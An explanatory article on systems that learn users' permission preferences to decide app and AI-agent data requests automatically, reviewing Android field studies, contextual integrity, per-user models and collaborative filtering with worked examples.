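# Learning users' approval preferences to automate permission decisions

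## What is a learned permission decision?

In a learned permission decision, a system allows or denies a program's request on a person's behalf by predicting from earlier answers what that person would choose. The request may concern data, a resource such as a phone's location sensor, or an action such as a payment. Researchers first built such predictors for smartphone apps and now propose them for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling external tools such as calendars, booking sites and file stores. In both settings, the purpose is to interrupt people less often while still doing what they want.

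Suppose a user has an agent that books her travel. For her first trip, the booking tool requests her date of birth to issue an international ticket and her calendar to find free days. She allows both requests. A hotel comparison site also requests her date of birth, and she denies it. A visa service requests the scan of her passport from her cloud drive, and she allows it. These four answers, each stored with the request that prompted it, make up her permission history.

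A month later she plans another trip abroad, and the booking tool again requests her date of birth. The tool, data and purpose match an earlier approval, so a predictor would allow the request without asking her. Then the same tool requests her passport scan for a domestic flight. She has approved sharing the scan before, but with a different recipient and for a different purpose, so a careful system would ask her.

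People seem to treat calendars and passport scans differently. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 participants to respond to requests for such data as if they were training a personal assistant. Participants could always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share. In the travel scenarios, 44 percent of the answers about the calendar were "always share". The cloud drive always held documents such as passport scans and visa records, and 18 percent of the answers about it were "always share", while 56 percent were "share but ask next time". Someone's approval of one request for a passport scan is therefore weak evidence of how they would answer the next.

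### Asking every time and asking once

A phone can't avoid prediction by asking the user every time, because apps make too many permission requests. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, modified the Android phones of 131 participants to record each time an app tried to read something sensitive, such as location, text messages or the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks. They logged roughly one such request every six seconds per participant, or about 14,000 a day.

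An agent may need several pieces of personal data to carry out a single instruction, and nobody knows in advance which ones, because the agent works out its steps as it goes. A list of permissions approved at installation therefore doesn't work, and prompting the user for every item defeats the point of delegating the task. Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, use the term "privacy fatigue" for when frequent interruptions lead people to disengage and lose effective control over their data. According to *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a paper on authorizing agents' tools, worn-out users either click "Allow" by reflex or grant blanket access that goes beyond what they intended.

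The usual remedy on phones has been ask on first use. The operating system asks the user the first time an app requests a permission, and applies the answer to every later request by that app for that permission. Both Android and iOS worked this way when Wijesekera and colleagues ran their study. But the first request may look nothing like the later ones. A user who allows an app to read her location for a map feature also unknowingly allows it to read her location for advertising. Earlier field work that Wijesekera and colleagues cite found that 79 percent of first requests exposed nothing; an app may, for instance, only check which location services the phone has. The user's answer to that harmless request then also applies to later requests that do read her location.

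Ask on first use is already a crude form of prediction, because it assumes the user's later answers will match the first. In the same study, this prediction matched participants' later answers about 84 percent of the time. A learned decision also reuses past answers, but it takes more of the circumstances into account and can indicate how uncertain it is.

Agent software uses both of the older options. *Options, Not Clicks* describes the typical prompt as a choice between approving a tool call once and granting a standing permission, labeled "Always Allow". An approval meant to let an agent read one public issue on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, may give it access to every repository that the tool can reach. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended toward two extremes. ChatGPT's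 chat mode required approval for every action that a permission policy covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to give that approval in advance. Agents that asked fewer questions relied on a second language model to review actions automatically, with little transparency or user control. Unlike a learned permission decision, such a review need not be based on the user's own answers.

Users can also write rules in advance, which helps with cases they foresee. However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that a rule set to "ask" still requires the user to decide on each covered action when it comes up.

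### The prediction task

The predictor receives a new permission request and up to four kinds of information:

- the request context, meaning who asks, for what data, for what purpose and what the user is doing;
- the user's permission history;
- traits of the user, such as age group, stated concern about privacy or the habit of locking the phone by hand;
- the answers that other users gave to similar requests.

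Not every system uses all four. Flemings and colleagues describe a version that needs only the first two. An agent remembers past requests, each paired with the user's judgment of "appropriate" or "inappropriate", and must infer the judgment for a new request. In their example, a user approved a bank's request for her full Social Security number to open an account, and the bank now requests part of the number for the same purpose. The agent can infer that this is appropriate because she has already agreed to share something more sensitive in the same circumstances. If she had approved only the partial number, the agent could not infer that a request for the full number was appropriate.

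Many predictors produce a number, in the simplest case the probability p that the user would answer "allow". The system then applies a confidence threshold, which is how certain it must be to decide without asking the user. With a threshold of 0.9, it allows the request if p is at least 0.9, denies it if p is at most 0.1, and otherwise asks the user, which is called escalation.

The following table applies that threshold to four new requests from the traveler's second trip. The probabilities are invented.

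| Permission request | p | System's decision | Her own answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking tool: date of birth, international ticket | 0.97 | allow | allow | correct |
| Booking tool: calendar, to find free days | 0.93 | allow | deny | false allow |
| Hotel site: date of birth, to check a minimum age | 0.06 | deny | allow | false deny |
| Booking tool: passport scan, domestic flight | 0.55 | ask | deny | escalation |

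She would have refused the calendar request because her calendar now lists medical appointments. The system allowed a request she would have denied, which is a false allow. Wijesekera and colleagues call this a privacy violation. The system made the opposite mistake with the hotel, blocking her date of birth when she had a reason to share it this time. This is a false deny, which they call a functionality loss because something the user wanted may stop working.

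Coverage is the share of requests that the system decides without asking, here three out of four, or 75 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would also send the calendar and hotel requests to the user. This would prevent both mistakes, but coverage would fall to 25 percent and she would face three questions instead of one. Accuracy on the requests that a system decides alone therefore means little without knowing its coverage. The volume of requests also matters. At the phone study's rate of one every six seconds, 90 percent coverage would still leave the user with a question every minute.

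The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a false allow is as bad for the user as twenty interruptions, and a false deny as bad as four. If p is the probability that the user would approve a request, allowing it without asking has an expected harm of 20 × (1 − p) interruptions, which is less than the one interruption of a prompt only if p exceeds 0.95. Denying without asking has an expected harm of 4 × p, so it is better than a prompt only if p is below 0.25. The two cut-offs need not be symmetric, and for most personal data they should not be, because, as Wijesekera and colleagues observe, a user can grant denied data later but cannot take back disclosed data. Using the same threshold for every item would also ignore that wrongly sharing a passport scan is worse than wrongly sharing a list of favorite films.

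### Contextual integrity

Much of this research takes its idea of context from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that protecting privacy requires gathering and sharing information in ways that fit the norms of the particular context, such as medicine or education. A patient who describes symptoms to a physician gives up no privacy, because the norms of health care call for sharing that information, but the physician would break those norms by passing the same facts to the patient's employer.

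*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a data flow by five parameters: the type of data, the subject it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the data moves, such as "with the subject's consent", "in confidence" or "as the law requires". When the traveler's agent sends her date of birth to the booking tool, the data type is a date of birth, the subject is the traveler, the sender is the agent, the recipient is the tool, and the transmission principle is that the data serves to issue a ticket. Her answer changed when only the recipient changed, from the booking tool to the hotel comparison site. The calendar is an awkward case because its entries are also about the people she meets, and no one has asked for their consent.

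Nissenbaum holds that a description that omits any of the five is ambiguous, and she cites two large vignette studies in which people's privacy expectations depended on all of them. By that standard, ask on first use is flawed because it stores only a recipient and a data type. Even the recipient is underspecified, since what matters in the theory is an actor's role, not its name. Google Maps is a navigator while the user follows its directions, but closer to a passive listener when it reads her location in the background. Wijesekera and colleagues use this difference in roles to explain why their participants' answers varied with whether the requesting app was visible.

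The list of parameters may be incomplete. Nissenbaum reports that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, has urged her to add one for how information is used, and that she is increasingly persuaded. Flemings and colleagues keep the list at five by including the purpose of the request in the transmission principle.

Researchers who build predictors adopt Nissenbaum's description of an information flow more readily than her test for judging it. *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, sets out that test. An evaluator first compares the flow with the norms of its context, and the analysis ends if the flow conforms. If the flow breaks a norm, or no norm covers it, the evaluator weighs the interests of those affected, moral and political principles, and the purposes of the context. The individual's preference does not settle the question at any step. Consent is one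 transmission principle among many, and Nissenbaum accepts that health information may sometimes have to go to public health officials against a patient's wishes.

A personal predictor replaces the norm with the user's own record. Flemings and colleagues justify this with the example of a restaurant that requests a phone number for a reservation. Most people find this acceptable, but a user who seldom shares anything may refuse, and a general norm gives the wrong answer for her. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) combines the two standards. The context limits what may appropriately be shared, and the user's own tolerance for disclosure narrows it further. This works well for users who want to share less than the norm allows, but less well for those who want to share more.

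### What the prediction is a prediction of

A system that decides for a user could base its decisions on what she would click, what she would want on reflection, or what is safe for anyone. These often agree, but they can differ, as with the passport scan for a domestic flight. The traveler might click "allow" because she is in a hurry to finish the booking. With a minute to think, she might notice that a domestic flight does not require a passport, and refuse. If an attacker has taken over the booking tool, sending the scan is unsafe whatever she clicks or wants.

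The click is the easiest to observe. To learn the considered wish, a researcher has to give people more time and information than an ordinary prompt does. Repeated approvals alone do not reveal it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about their agents' requests and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

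Safety is a different target from preference because it depends on facts about the recipient and the software that the user may be unable to know. Safety rules also tend to apply to everyone. Michael and Roesner describe a policy that blocks passport data from going to any website except recognized airlines. It would stop many thefts, but it would also obstruct customers of a specialist travel service and still release the data of someone who never wants to share it. Predicting each user's decisions avoids both problems but can't guarantee that a rule will always be enforced. Flemings and colleagues assume that requests are authentic or at least not designed to manipulate the agent. *Options, Not Clicks* objects to using language models for prediction, arguing that a probable answer cannot enforce a constraint that must always hold.

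Most studies of learned permission decisions measure the first target, or a stand-in for it. Wu and colleagues collected answers about imagined tasks. The phone study came closer to daily life, since its prompts appeared just after an app had made a real request, but Wijesekera and colleagues told participants that their answers would not change what the phone did. They regard those answers as the truer preferences, because nobody had to choose between privacy and a working app, and they expect that people would deny less if a denial had consequences. So even what a person clicks depends on the consequences for them. These studies count a decision as correct if it matches the recorded answer. If the traveler approves the passport scan in a hurry and regrets it an hour later, a system that would have approved it too still counts as correct.

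## How does a phone predict its user's choice from context?

The idea of predicting permission decisions from context came from three field studies that researchers at the University of British Columbia and the University of California, Berkeley, ran on Android phones between 2014 and 2017. The researchers first looked for circumstances that change people's decisions, and ended with a predictor that ran on participants' phones and withheld data from apps.

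### Visible and hidden apps

In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones to use for a week in place of their own. The phones recorded which app made each permission request, whether the user could see that app, and whether the screen was on. The researchers worried that asking questions during the week would reveal an interest in privacy and change how people behaved, so the phones took occasional screenshots instead. One shows a game of Solitaire being played while Spotify, running in the background, scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal the phone's location. At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots and said whether they had expected each request and whether they would have blocked it.

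Participants in a study by Wijesekera and colleagues would have blocked 35 percent of the requests. They considered 53 percent of the requests they refused irrelevant to what the app was doing. "It wasn't doing anything that needed my current location," one explained. Participants were also more willing to accept a request from an app they could see, with a correlation of 0.42 between visibility and the decision. When an app is visible, the user has a chance to guess why it needs the data. But three quarters of all requests came from apps that the user could not see, mostly because the screen was off.

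The researchers also found that ask-on-first-use matched users' later answers only 51.3 percent of the time. When they treated a visible app and a hidden app as separate cases, each with its own first question, agreement rose to 83.5 percent and the number of prompts per user rose from 16 to 29. This suggested that asking once more when an app first makes its request while hidden would be an easy fix, but it had no effect in the next study.

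### Defaulters and Contextuals

For their 2017 study, Wijesekera and colleagues had 131 members of a research panel in Buffalo, New York, use modified phones for an average of 32 days in early 2016. About once a day, the phone picked a request that an app had just made and prompted the user to say whether they would have permitted it, given the choice. It picked frequent kinds of request more often, since these would cause most of the interruptions in a real system, and showed at most three prompts for the same combination of app, permission and visibility.

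Participants chose "deny" for 60 percent of the 4,224 prompts they answered, knowing that their answers had no effect on the phone. Wi-Fi scans accounted for 55 percent of the prompts, direct readings of location for 21 percent, and reading text messages for 17 percent. The study is therefore mostly about whether apps may learn a user's location. It did not cover the camera, the microphone or the address book.

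Visibility again affected the answers, but less than before, with an effect size of 0.22. Wijesekera and colleagues sorted participants by their denial rate, the share of prompts they answered with "deny". People who denied less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of prompts nearly always gave the same answer, so the researchers called them Defaulters. They called everyone else Contextuals. Defaulters made up 53 percent of the sample. The app's visibility significantly affected the Contextuals' answers, but the researchers detected no significant effect on the Defaulters' answers.

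That contrast follows partly from the definition. Someone who denies 95 percent of requests gives too few "allow" answers for visibility, or anything else, to explain. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. Participants answered about 32 prompts each, and a fourth departure from their usual answer would change a person from a Defaulter to a Contextual. Wijesekera and colleagues expect the proportions to change when denials have consequences, since many of their Defaulters refused nearly everything when refusing had none. The split is still useful for interpreting the results, because almost any method can predict a Defaulter's answers.

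### From 16,000 features to two denial rates

A predictor needs each request described as a list of numbers, called features. From the phones' logs, Wijesekera and colleagues built about 16,000 candidate features, many of them tied to a specific app or action. Most participants had never used most of those apps, so the data was sparse. They cut the list by testing which features correlated with the answers, by measuring how much each one helped an ensemble of decision trees, and by using a matrix technique that condenses overlapping columns. They report keeping 20 features, although their table lists 16. These fall into three groups:

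- Behavioral features describe the user's habits, such as how often she unlocks the phone with a PIN, whether she presses the lock button or lets the screen time out, how long she spends on calls, and what share of the websites she visits use encryption.
- Runtime features describe the request, namely the permission, the visibility of the requesting app and the time of day. An early version also included the user's ID.
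- Aggregate features summarize how the user answered similar requests before. One, labeled A1, is her denial rate for the same requesting app, permission and visibility. The other, A2, replaces the requesting app with whichever app is on the screen at the time.

Suppose a user has answered three prompts about a weather app reading her location while hidden, and denied two. The next time the app does this, A1 is 2/3. If her banking app is open at the time, and she has denied all four location requests that hidden apps made while it was open, A2 is 1. Because A2 doesn't depend on which app made the request, it can be used for an app she has never answered a prompt about. Wijesekera and colleagues suggest that people may be warier while a sensitive app is open, whichever app makes the request.

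The researchers gave these features to a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting cases into two classes. It treats each answered prompt as a point whose coordinates are the feature values, and looks for the boundary that separates the "allow" points from the "deny" points with the widest gap. A flat boundary can't describe a user who refuses requests during working hours but allows them before and after. The researchers therefore used a version that compares requests by similarity and lets the boundary curve. The similarity of two requests x and x′ is

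K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two points. The similarity is 1 for identical requests and falls toward 0 as they differ more, and γ sets how quickly it falls. A new request x then receives the score

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where the sum runs over the past prompts xᵢ, yᵢ is +1 if the answer was "deny" and −1 if it was "allow", and b is a constant. Training sets the weights αᵢ, which are zero for all prompts except those close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. These are the support vectors. A positive score means "deny" and a negative one "allow". A further step converts the score into a probability, which the system can compare with a confidence threshold.

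Wijesekera and colleagues trained one such model on everybody's answers, with equal numbers of "allow" and "deny" so that it would not just learn that denials were more common. With only the runtime features and the user's ID, its median accuracy was 83.7 percent, slightly worse than ask-on-first-use. The median was 83.9 percent when the behavioral features replaced the ID, and 92.2 percent when the two denial rates replaced it.

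So nearly all of the improvement came from the user's own past answers to similar requests. These features also had the highest information gain, a measure of how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the answer. It was 0.57 for A1 and 0.56 for A2, but only 0.005 for the permission and 0.001 for visibility. The low figure for visibility is compatible with the 2015 study because visibility is part of the definition of both denial rates. A user's past answers when the same app was hidden are very useful for predicting the next answer, even though visibility alone is of little use.

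The behavioral features performed almost exactly as well as the user ID they replaced, so they may have worked mainly by revealing whose phone it was. A person's usual time on calls is fairly distinctive among 131 people, and the model already had other answers from the same person. Wijesekera and colleagues also found that habits carry some information about people whose answers the model has never received, but the best version of their classifier doesn't use behavioral features.

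### Accuracy under different tests

The study's accuracy figures come from different tests. The following table gives them as percentages, each the median across participants.

| Method | Test | All | Contextuals | Defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask on install | Allow everything and compare with the answers | 25.0 | 44.1 | 6.0 |
| Ask on first use | Apply the first answer to later requests by the same app for the same permission | 84.6 | 64.5 | 93.3 |
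| Classifier with denial rates | Train on a random four fifths of all answers and predict the rest | 92.2 | 75.5 | 99.2 |
| Classifier after 12 chosen prompts | Train on other users and the user's first answers, then predict her later ones | 96.8 | about 80 | near 100 |

Ask on install was the older Android rule, under which installing an app granted all its permissions. It matches a participant's choice only when she would have allowed the request, so its score of 25 percent means the median participant denied three quarters of her prompts.

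Ask on first use was 84.6 percent accurate, far above the 51.3 percent in the 2015 study. Asking separately about visible and hidden apps no longer helped, since accuracy with the extra questions was 83.3 percent, and Contextuals gained nothing from them either. The two studies are hard to reconcile on this point. The 2015 figure is probably less reliable, because that study relied on what people said about screenshots up to a week after the event. Even 84.6 percent may overstate the rule's accuracy, because the simulation left out the harmless first requests whose answers a real phone would reuse.

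To get the classifier's 92.2 percent, the researchers shuffled all the answers, divided them into five parts, and predicted each part from the other four. The classifier therefore had an average of about 24 answers from each participant, twice as many as asking on first use would have collected. Some of these answers came later in the month than the ones it was predicting, which would be impossible on a real phone. A simpler classifier that received the answers in time order still reached 93.8 percent, so the shuffling does not seem to explain the result.

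The method in the last row is meant to ask fewer questions. The classifier is first trained on other users' answers, which alone gave only 66.6 percent accuracy. The phone then asks the new user once about each new combination of app, permission and visibility, and retrains the classifier on her answers. The questions therefore cover many kinds of request rather than repeating the most common ones. After 12 prompts, median accuracy on the user's later answers was 96.8 percent.

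Wijesekera and colleagues say 12 answers beat 24 because of how the questions were chosen, but the test also changed. Participants met about 16 of these combinations on average during the study, so after 12 first-time questions, most of the remaining prompts probably repeated a combination the user had already answered. Such repeats are easier to predict than a random selection of prompts.

The overall figure is also a poor measure of how well the classifier works for the people who need a predictor most. Defaulters were 53 percent of the sample, and the classifier was almost always right about them after six prompts. If it predicted every Defaulter more accurately than any Contextual, the median participant would be a Defaulter, and the median accuracy would not reflect how badly the classifier did on Contextuals. For Contextuals, Wijesekera and colleagues report 43 percent fewer errors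 than with ask on first use. Ask on first use was wrong about them 35.5 percent of the time, so the classifier must still have been wrong about 20 percent of the time, which makes its accuracy for this group about 80 percent, compared with 96.8 percent overall.

In the random-split test, 54 percent of the classifier's errors were false allows and 46 percent were false denies. False allows made up 4.2 percent of its decisions, compared with 10 percent for ask on first use. Wijesekera and colleagues treat the nearly even split of errors as a sign that the classifier is not biased toward either answer. But they consider a false allow the worse mistake, so a bias toward denying would fit their view better.

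### Users whom the classifier could not predict

The classifier's probabilities show which of its decisions are uncertain. Wijesekera and colleagues counted a decision as confident if the more likely answer had a probability above 0.6, a much lower threshold than the 0.9 in the traveler's example. After 12 prompts, every decision was confident for 121 of the 131 participants, and the classifier's median accuracy for them was 98 percent. The other 10 participants, all Contextuals, each had at least one decision that was not confident, and median accuracy for them was 60 percent, not much better than chance.

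Escalating low-confidence decisions would not have solved the problem, because on average only 18 percent of these participants' decisions fell below the confidence threshold. Even if the classifier had got all of those wrong, they would account for less than half of its errors, so it must also have got many high-confidence decisions wrong. Low confidence on a few requests was more useful for identifying people whose preferences the classifier had failed to learn than for predicting which requests it would get wrong.

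The phone also could not have asked about every uncertain request, because at the rate of data exposure in the 2015 study, that would have meant a prompt every minute and a half. Wijesekera and colleagues don't know why these people were hard to predict. The users may have answered at random, or they may have relied on circumstances that the phone did not record, such as why an app wanted the data. Asking more questions would help only if they relied on such circumstances and the phone began to record them. The researchers suggest limiting the prompts for such users and accepting lower accuracy, or returning them to ask-on-first-use.

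Apps might also try to exploit the classifier. An app controls when it makes a request, so it can choose to do so while it is visible, at night or while a particular other app is open. Wijesekera and colleagues varied every value that an app could control and found no conclusive way for an app to obtain data without the user's consent. They describe this as a preliminary check, and they report accuracy on the assumption that apps do not try to manipulate the classifier.

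### When a denial takes effect

All of these results come from answers that had no consequences. In *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018) put the classifier into the Android operating system and used it to make permission decisions. They recruited participants through Craigslist, without mentioning privacy, and gave them phones to use for a week. After technical failures and other losses, 37 people remained.

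The phone came with a classifier trained on data from the 131 participants in the earlier study. Each new user answered 12 prompts, at most four a day, and the phone retrained the classifier on those answers without sending them to a server. The classifier used the permission, the app's visibility and the two denial rates. The researchers had also included the time of day, but removed it after pilot participants complained that the phone was slow.

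An app that fails to get the data it expects may crash, and users who blame the denial may start allowing everything. To avoid this, the phone usually gave apps harmless substitute data when it denied a request. An app that requested the microphone received a recording of a whale song, and an app that requested the address book received only the contacts it had added itself. The researchers did not invent phone numbers, since a made-up number might belong to somebody. The substitutes worked well for most participants. The classifier refused more than 2,000 requests per person per day. Two phones accounted for nearly all of the permission errors, and apps on the other phones ran into about three a day.

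Participants denied 24 percent of prompts, compared with 60 percent in the earlier study. Wijesekera and colleagues had predicted such a drop and attribute it to the new consequences. That is plausible, but it is unclear how much of the drop was due to consequences alone, because the studies also differed in their participants and in the permissions they covered, and Wi-Fi scans had dominated the earlier one.

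After the training period, the researchers compared the classifier's decisions with 640 further answers. They had to leave out six participants because of a software bug. For the other 31, the classifier's median accuracy was 90.2 percent, compared with 80 percent for ask on first use, so the classifier's error rate was about half as high. These figures are rough because each person gave only about 21 test answers, so a single disagreement changes someone's accuracy by almost five points.

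The paper's abstract reports a larger reduction, of 75 percent, and describes it as fewer privacy violations, although it covers errors of both kinds. The figure comes from a later test in which the researchers ran a different implementation of the classifier on a computer instead of the phones. Using the answers of all 37 participants, it reached a median accuracy of 94.7 percent. The researchers attribute the phone version's lower accuracy to how it selected its initial training data, and say they could fix this.

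On the phones themselves, the drop in false allows was probably smaller. Two thirds of the errors under ask on first use were false allows, which comes to about 13 percent of decisions. Most of the classifier's errors were false allows too, so they made up between about 5 and 10 percent of its decisions, if the medians are close to the overall rates. The classifier also remained poor at predicting denials. Its F-score, which is 1 if a method catches every case of a class without false alarms, was 0.50 for denials, compared with 0.45 for ask on first use. For approvals, the score rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

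The classifier's uncertainty triggered a prompt for only four participants, once each. The phone decided almost everything else on its own, so users would discover mistakes only if they looked for them. A screen listed recent decisions and let users overrule them, but 22 of the 37 participants never opened it. When an app crashed, most people restarted the app or the phone, and few thought to check whether the phone had denied the app access to something. Corrections made on that screen did not retrain the classifier, because the phone could not determine which circumstances had prompted them.

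### One model for each user

In *SmarPer*, a Swiss-led project published in 2017, Olejnik, Dacosta and colleagues gave each user a separate model, trained only on that person's decisions. They also added a third answer, "obfuscate", which gives an app less precise data. For location, the app receives the center of a square 10 kilometers wide, which is enough for a weather forecast.

Over at least 10 days, 41 participants made 8,521 decisions about 23 popular apps' access to location, contacts and storage. The phone carried out each decision, so a denial could break an app, as in the 2018 study. Most participants were students and most were highly concerned about privacy, so they were not typical phone users. They allowed 42 percent of requests, obfuscated 27 percent and denied 31 percent.

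Olejnik and colleagues treated the three answers as steps on a single scale of privacy, with −1 for "allow", 0 for "obfuscate" and +1 for "deny". For each user, the model calculates

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise

where each x is a feature of the request and each β is a weight that the model learns from this user's decisions. It allows the request if the result is −0.5 or less, denies it if the result is above 0.5, and obfuscates in between. The method is called Bayesian linear regression because it calculates a range of plausible weights instead of a single best set. That range also tells the system how uncertain each prediction is.

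The model predicted 80 percent of decisions correctly. Always repeating the user's most frequent answer so far gave 70 percent, and a fixed policy that participants had written for each app in a survey gave 61 percent. These figures are not comparable with those for the Berkeley classifier, which chose between only two answers. The model made the worst kind of mistake, allowing something that the user had denied, in 0.6 percent of cases, compared with 7.1 percent for the fixed policy. Most of the model's errors were one step off, such as obfuscating a location that the user wanted to withhold entirely.

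The strongest single cue was whether the app was in the foreground, and a model with only this feature beat both the fixed policy and the repeated answer. So people treated visible and hidden apps differently in a second, independent set of decisions. Some of the other features the researchers selected are harder to interpret, such as the battery level and the day of the month. In a study lasting a couple of weeks, the day of the month may just track how participants' answers changed as they got used to the prompts.

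When Olejnik and colleagues trained a single SmarPer model on everyone's decisions, it did much worse than models trained for each user, and one version did worse than even the repeated answer. Wijesekera and colleagues had succeeded with a single model for all users, probably because its features included each user's denial rates, which let it adapt to the individual. The shared SmarPer models had no such record of the user's past answers. Both projects needed the individual's history, which Wijesekera and colleagues supplied through the features and Olejnik and colleagues through the weights of each user's model.

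SmarPer made no decisions during the study. The phones prompted participants about 17 times a day, and the researchers tested their models afterward on the recorded answers. They tried to determine when a model would be certain enough to act alone, but had too little data. They also state that SmarPer is meant to copy the user's decisions, including poor ones, rather than to protect privacy.

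## How much can other people's choices tell about one user?

A new user has no permission history, so the system lacks her own denial rates, which the Berkeley classifier relied on most. The system can ask her many questions or use the answers of people who have already answered them. One way to use their answers is to sort existing users into a few user profiles, groups with similar permission choices. The system asks the new user enough questions to place her in a profile, then predicts that she will answer as its members do. The other way, collaborative filtering, compares her answers with each existing user's individually and gives more weight to people who have agreed with her. Researchers have since tried collaborative filtering in AI agents as well.

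### Four users and five requests

The following answers are invented. Dana has a new phone and has answered three questions. The system has to predict the other two answers.

| Permission request | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map app: location | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Chat app: address book | allow | deny | allow | deny |
| Weather app: location while hidden | allow | deny | deny | deny |
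| Payment app: address book | allow | deny | allow | ? |
| Delivery app: location | allow | allow | deny | ? |

Without any answers from Dana, the best guess is what most people chose, which is "allow" for both the payment app and the delivery app.

Profiles improve on this. Ana and Carla differ on two requests, while Ben differs from each of them on three, so a system that forms two profiles would put Ana and Carla in one and Ben in the other. (A real profile would have many more members.) The chat app's request distinguishes the profiles, because Ana and Carla allow it and Ben denies it. Dana also denies it, so after one question the system puts her in Ben's profile and predicts that she will deny the payment app and allow the delivery app. Asking about the map app would not have helped, because everyone allows it.

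Collaborative filtering uses all three of Dana's answers. Each other user v gets a weight wᵥ, the number of agreements with Dana minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of requests both have answered. Ben's weight is 3/3 = 1, Carla's is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3, and Ana's is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. With "allow" as +1 and "deny" as −1, the score for a request is

score = Σ wᵥaᵥ / Σ |wᵥ|

where aᵥ is user v's answer to that request. For the payment app, this gives (−1/3 − 1 + 1/3) / (5/3) = −0.6, a fairly clear "deny". For the delivery app, it gives (−1/3 + 1 − 1/3) / (5/3) = 0.2, a weak "allow". If the system acts alone only on scores beyond 0.5 in either direction, it denies the payment app's request and asks Dana about the delivery app. Should she then refuse, the profile method would have made a false allow that collaborative filtering avoided, at the cost of two more questions at the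 start.

### Profiles from 4.8 million phones

Real users rarely have the same apps. In *Reconciling Mobile App Privacy and Usability on Smartphones*, Liu, Lin and Sadeh (2013) found that two randomly chosen people had only about three apps in common out of 23, too few to compare them reliably. They had the settings of 4.8 million users of LBE Privacy Guard, most of them in mainland China. This app ran on rooted Android phones, whose owners have full control of the operating system, and let users set each of 12 permissions to "allow", "deny" or "ask" for every app on the phone.

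Because many users had never changed a setting, Liu and colleagues kept only those who had at least 20 apps that requested permissions and had manually chosen "deny" or "ask" at least once. That left 239,402 users, 5 percent of the total, and 12,119 apps. At least 80 percent of users agreed on 64 percent of the settings for the 100 most popular apps, and on 51 percent of all settings with at least five users. A single default would therefore suit at least 80 percent of users for only about half of the settings.

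To compare people with different apps, the researchers summarized each user's choices by permission. If a user has allowed a permission a times and refused it r times, her value for that permission is (a − r)/(a + r). Someone who lets three apps read her location and refuses one scores 0.5 for location. This gives each user a list of 12 numbers, one per permission. A method called k-means then groups users with similar lists. It starts with K centers, assigns each user to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its users, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

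Liu and colleagues compared different numbers of profiles by how well the profiles predicted settings, how easily a few permissions could describe them, and how many users stayed in the same profile when the researchers left out a tenth of the data. Three profiles scored best overall, although the researchers distrusted their measure of how easy profiles were to describe and thought a somewhat larger number could work. One group always refused far more than the others. With six profiles, a second cautious group appeared that treated location very differently from the first.

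The study's main accuracy figure, 87.8 percent, comes from a classifier that predicted each setting from the user, the app, the permission and the 12-number summary. Without the summary, accuracy was 85.0 percent. The researchers trained the classifier on nine tenths of the users, plus a random fifth of each remaining user's apps. They then tested it on the remaining users' other apps. The training data therefore included about four apps, or roughly 12 settings, from each test user.

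When users also answered questions about the 10 percent of settings where the classifier's predictions were least certain, about five per user, accuracy rose to 91.8 percent. That figure counts the users' answers as correct predictions. Accuracy on the remaining settings works out at about 91 percent.

Wijesekera and colleagues object that these people had chosen to install a privacy tool, and that Liu and colleagues had removed contradictory decisions, where a user first denied a permission and later allowed it. The first objection is largely right. Some users had not sought out LBE, because it came preinstalled on one popular version of Android. But Liu and colleagues kept only users who had restricted something, which again selected for people who cared about permissions.

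The reason given for the second objection is a minor problem, because Liu and colleagues kept each user's final setting and only 0.06 percent of the original users went back and forth during the ten days of data. The bigger problem is that a setting, like ask-on-first-use, records only one answer per app and permission, whether or not the app is visible. The 87.8 percent therefore measures how well other people's choices help predict a fixed setting, which is easier than predicting decisions that vary between requests.

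### Adding the purpose of a request

The LBE settings also didn't take into account why an app requested the data. In *Modeling Users' Mobile App Privacy Preferences*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2014) inferred the purpose from the app's code. Apps often include ready-made libraries, for instance to show advertisements or connect to a social network. If only an advertising library read the location, they labeled the purpose advertising. If the app's own code read it, they labeled the purpose "internal", without knowing exactly what the app did with the data. Sadeh (2014), a co-author, reported in a talk that the analysis worked on 89,903 apps, 83 percent of those tried, and failed mainly where developers had obfuscated their code.

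Lin and colleagues then asked 725 people how willing they were to grant a particular permission to a particular app for a particular purpose, and collected 21,657 ratings covering 837 apps. Willingness depended strongly on the purpose. The researchers sorted the participants into four profiles, and in 2016 the same group tested an assistant that used profiles of this kind to recommend settings.

Separate settings for each purpose would fit people's preferences better, but people would have many more settings to choose. Someone with 36 apps, each with three permissions, has 108 settings, and three possible purposes raise that to 324. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Smullen, Feng and colleagues (2020) examined whether profiles could make up for the extra settings. They surveyed 994 Android users in the United States about access to contacts, calendar and location. Each participant saw six apps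 from a pool of 108 and said whether they would allow each permission, first with no purpose mentioned, then for internal use, advertising and an unspecified purpose.

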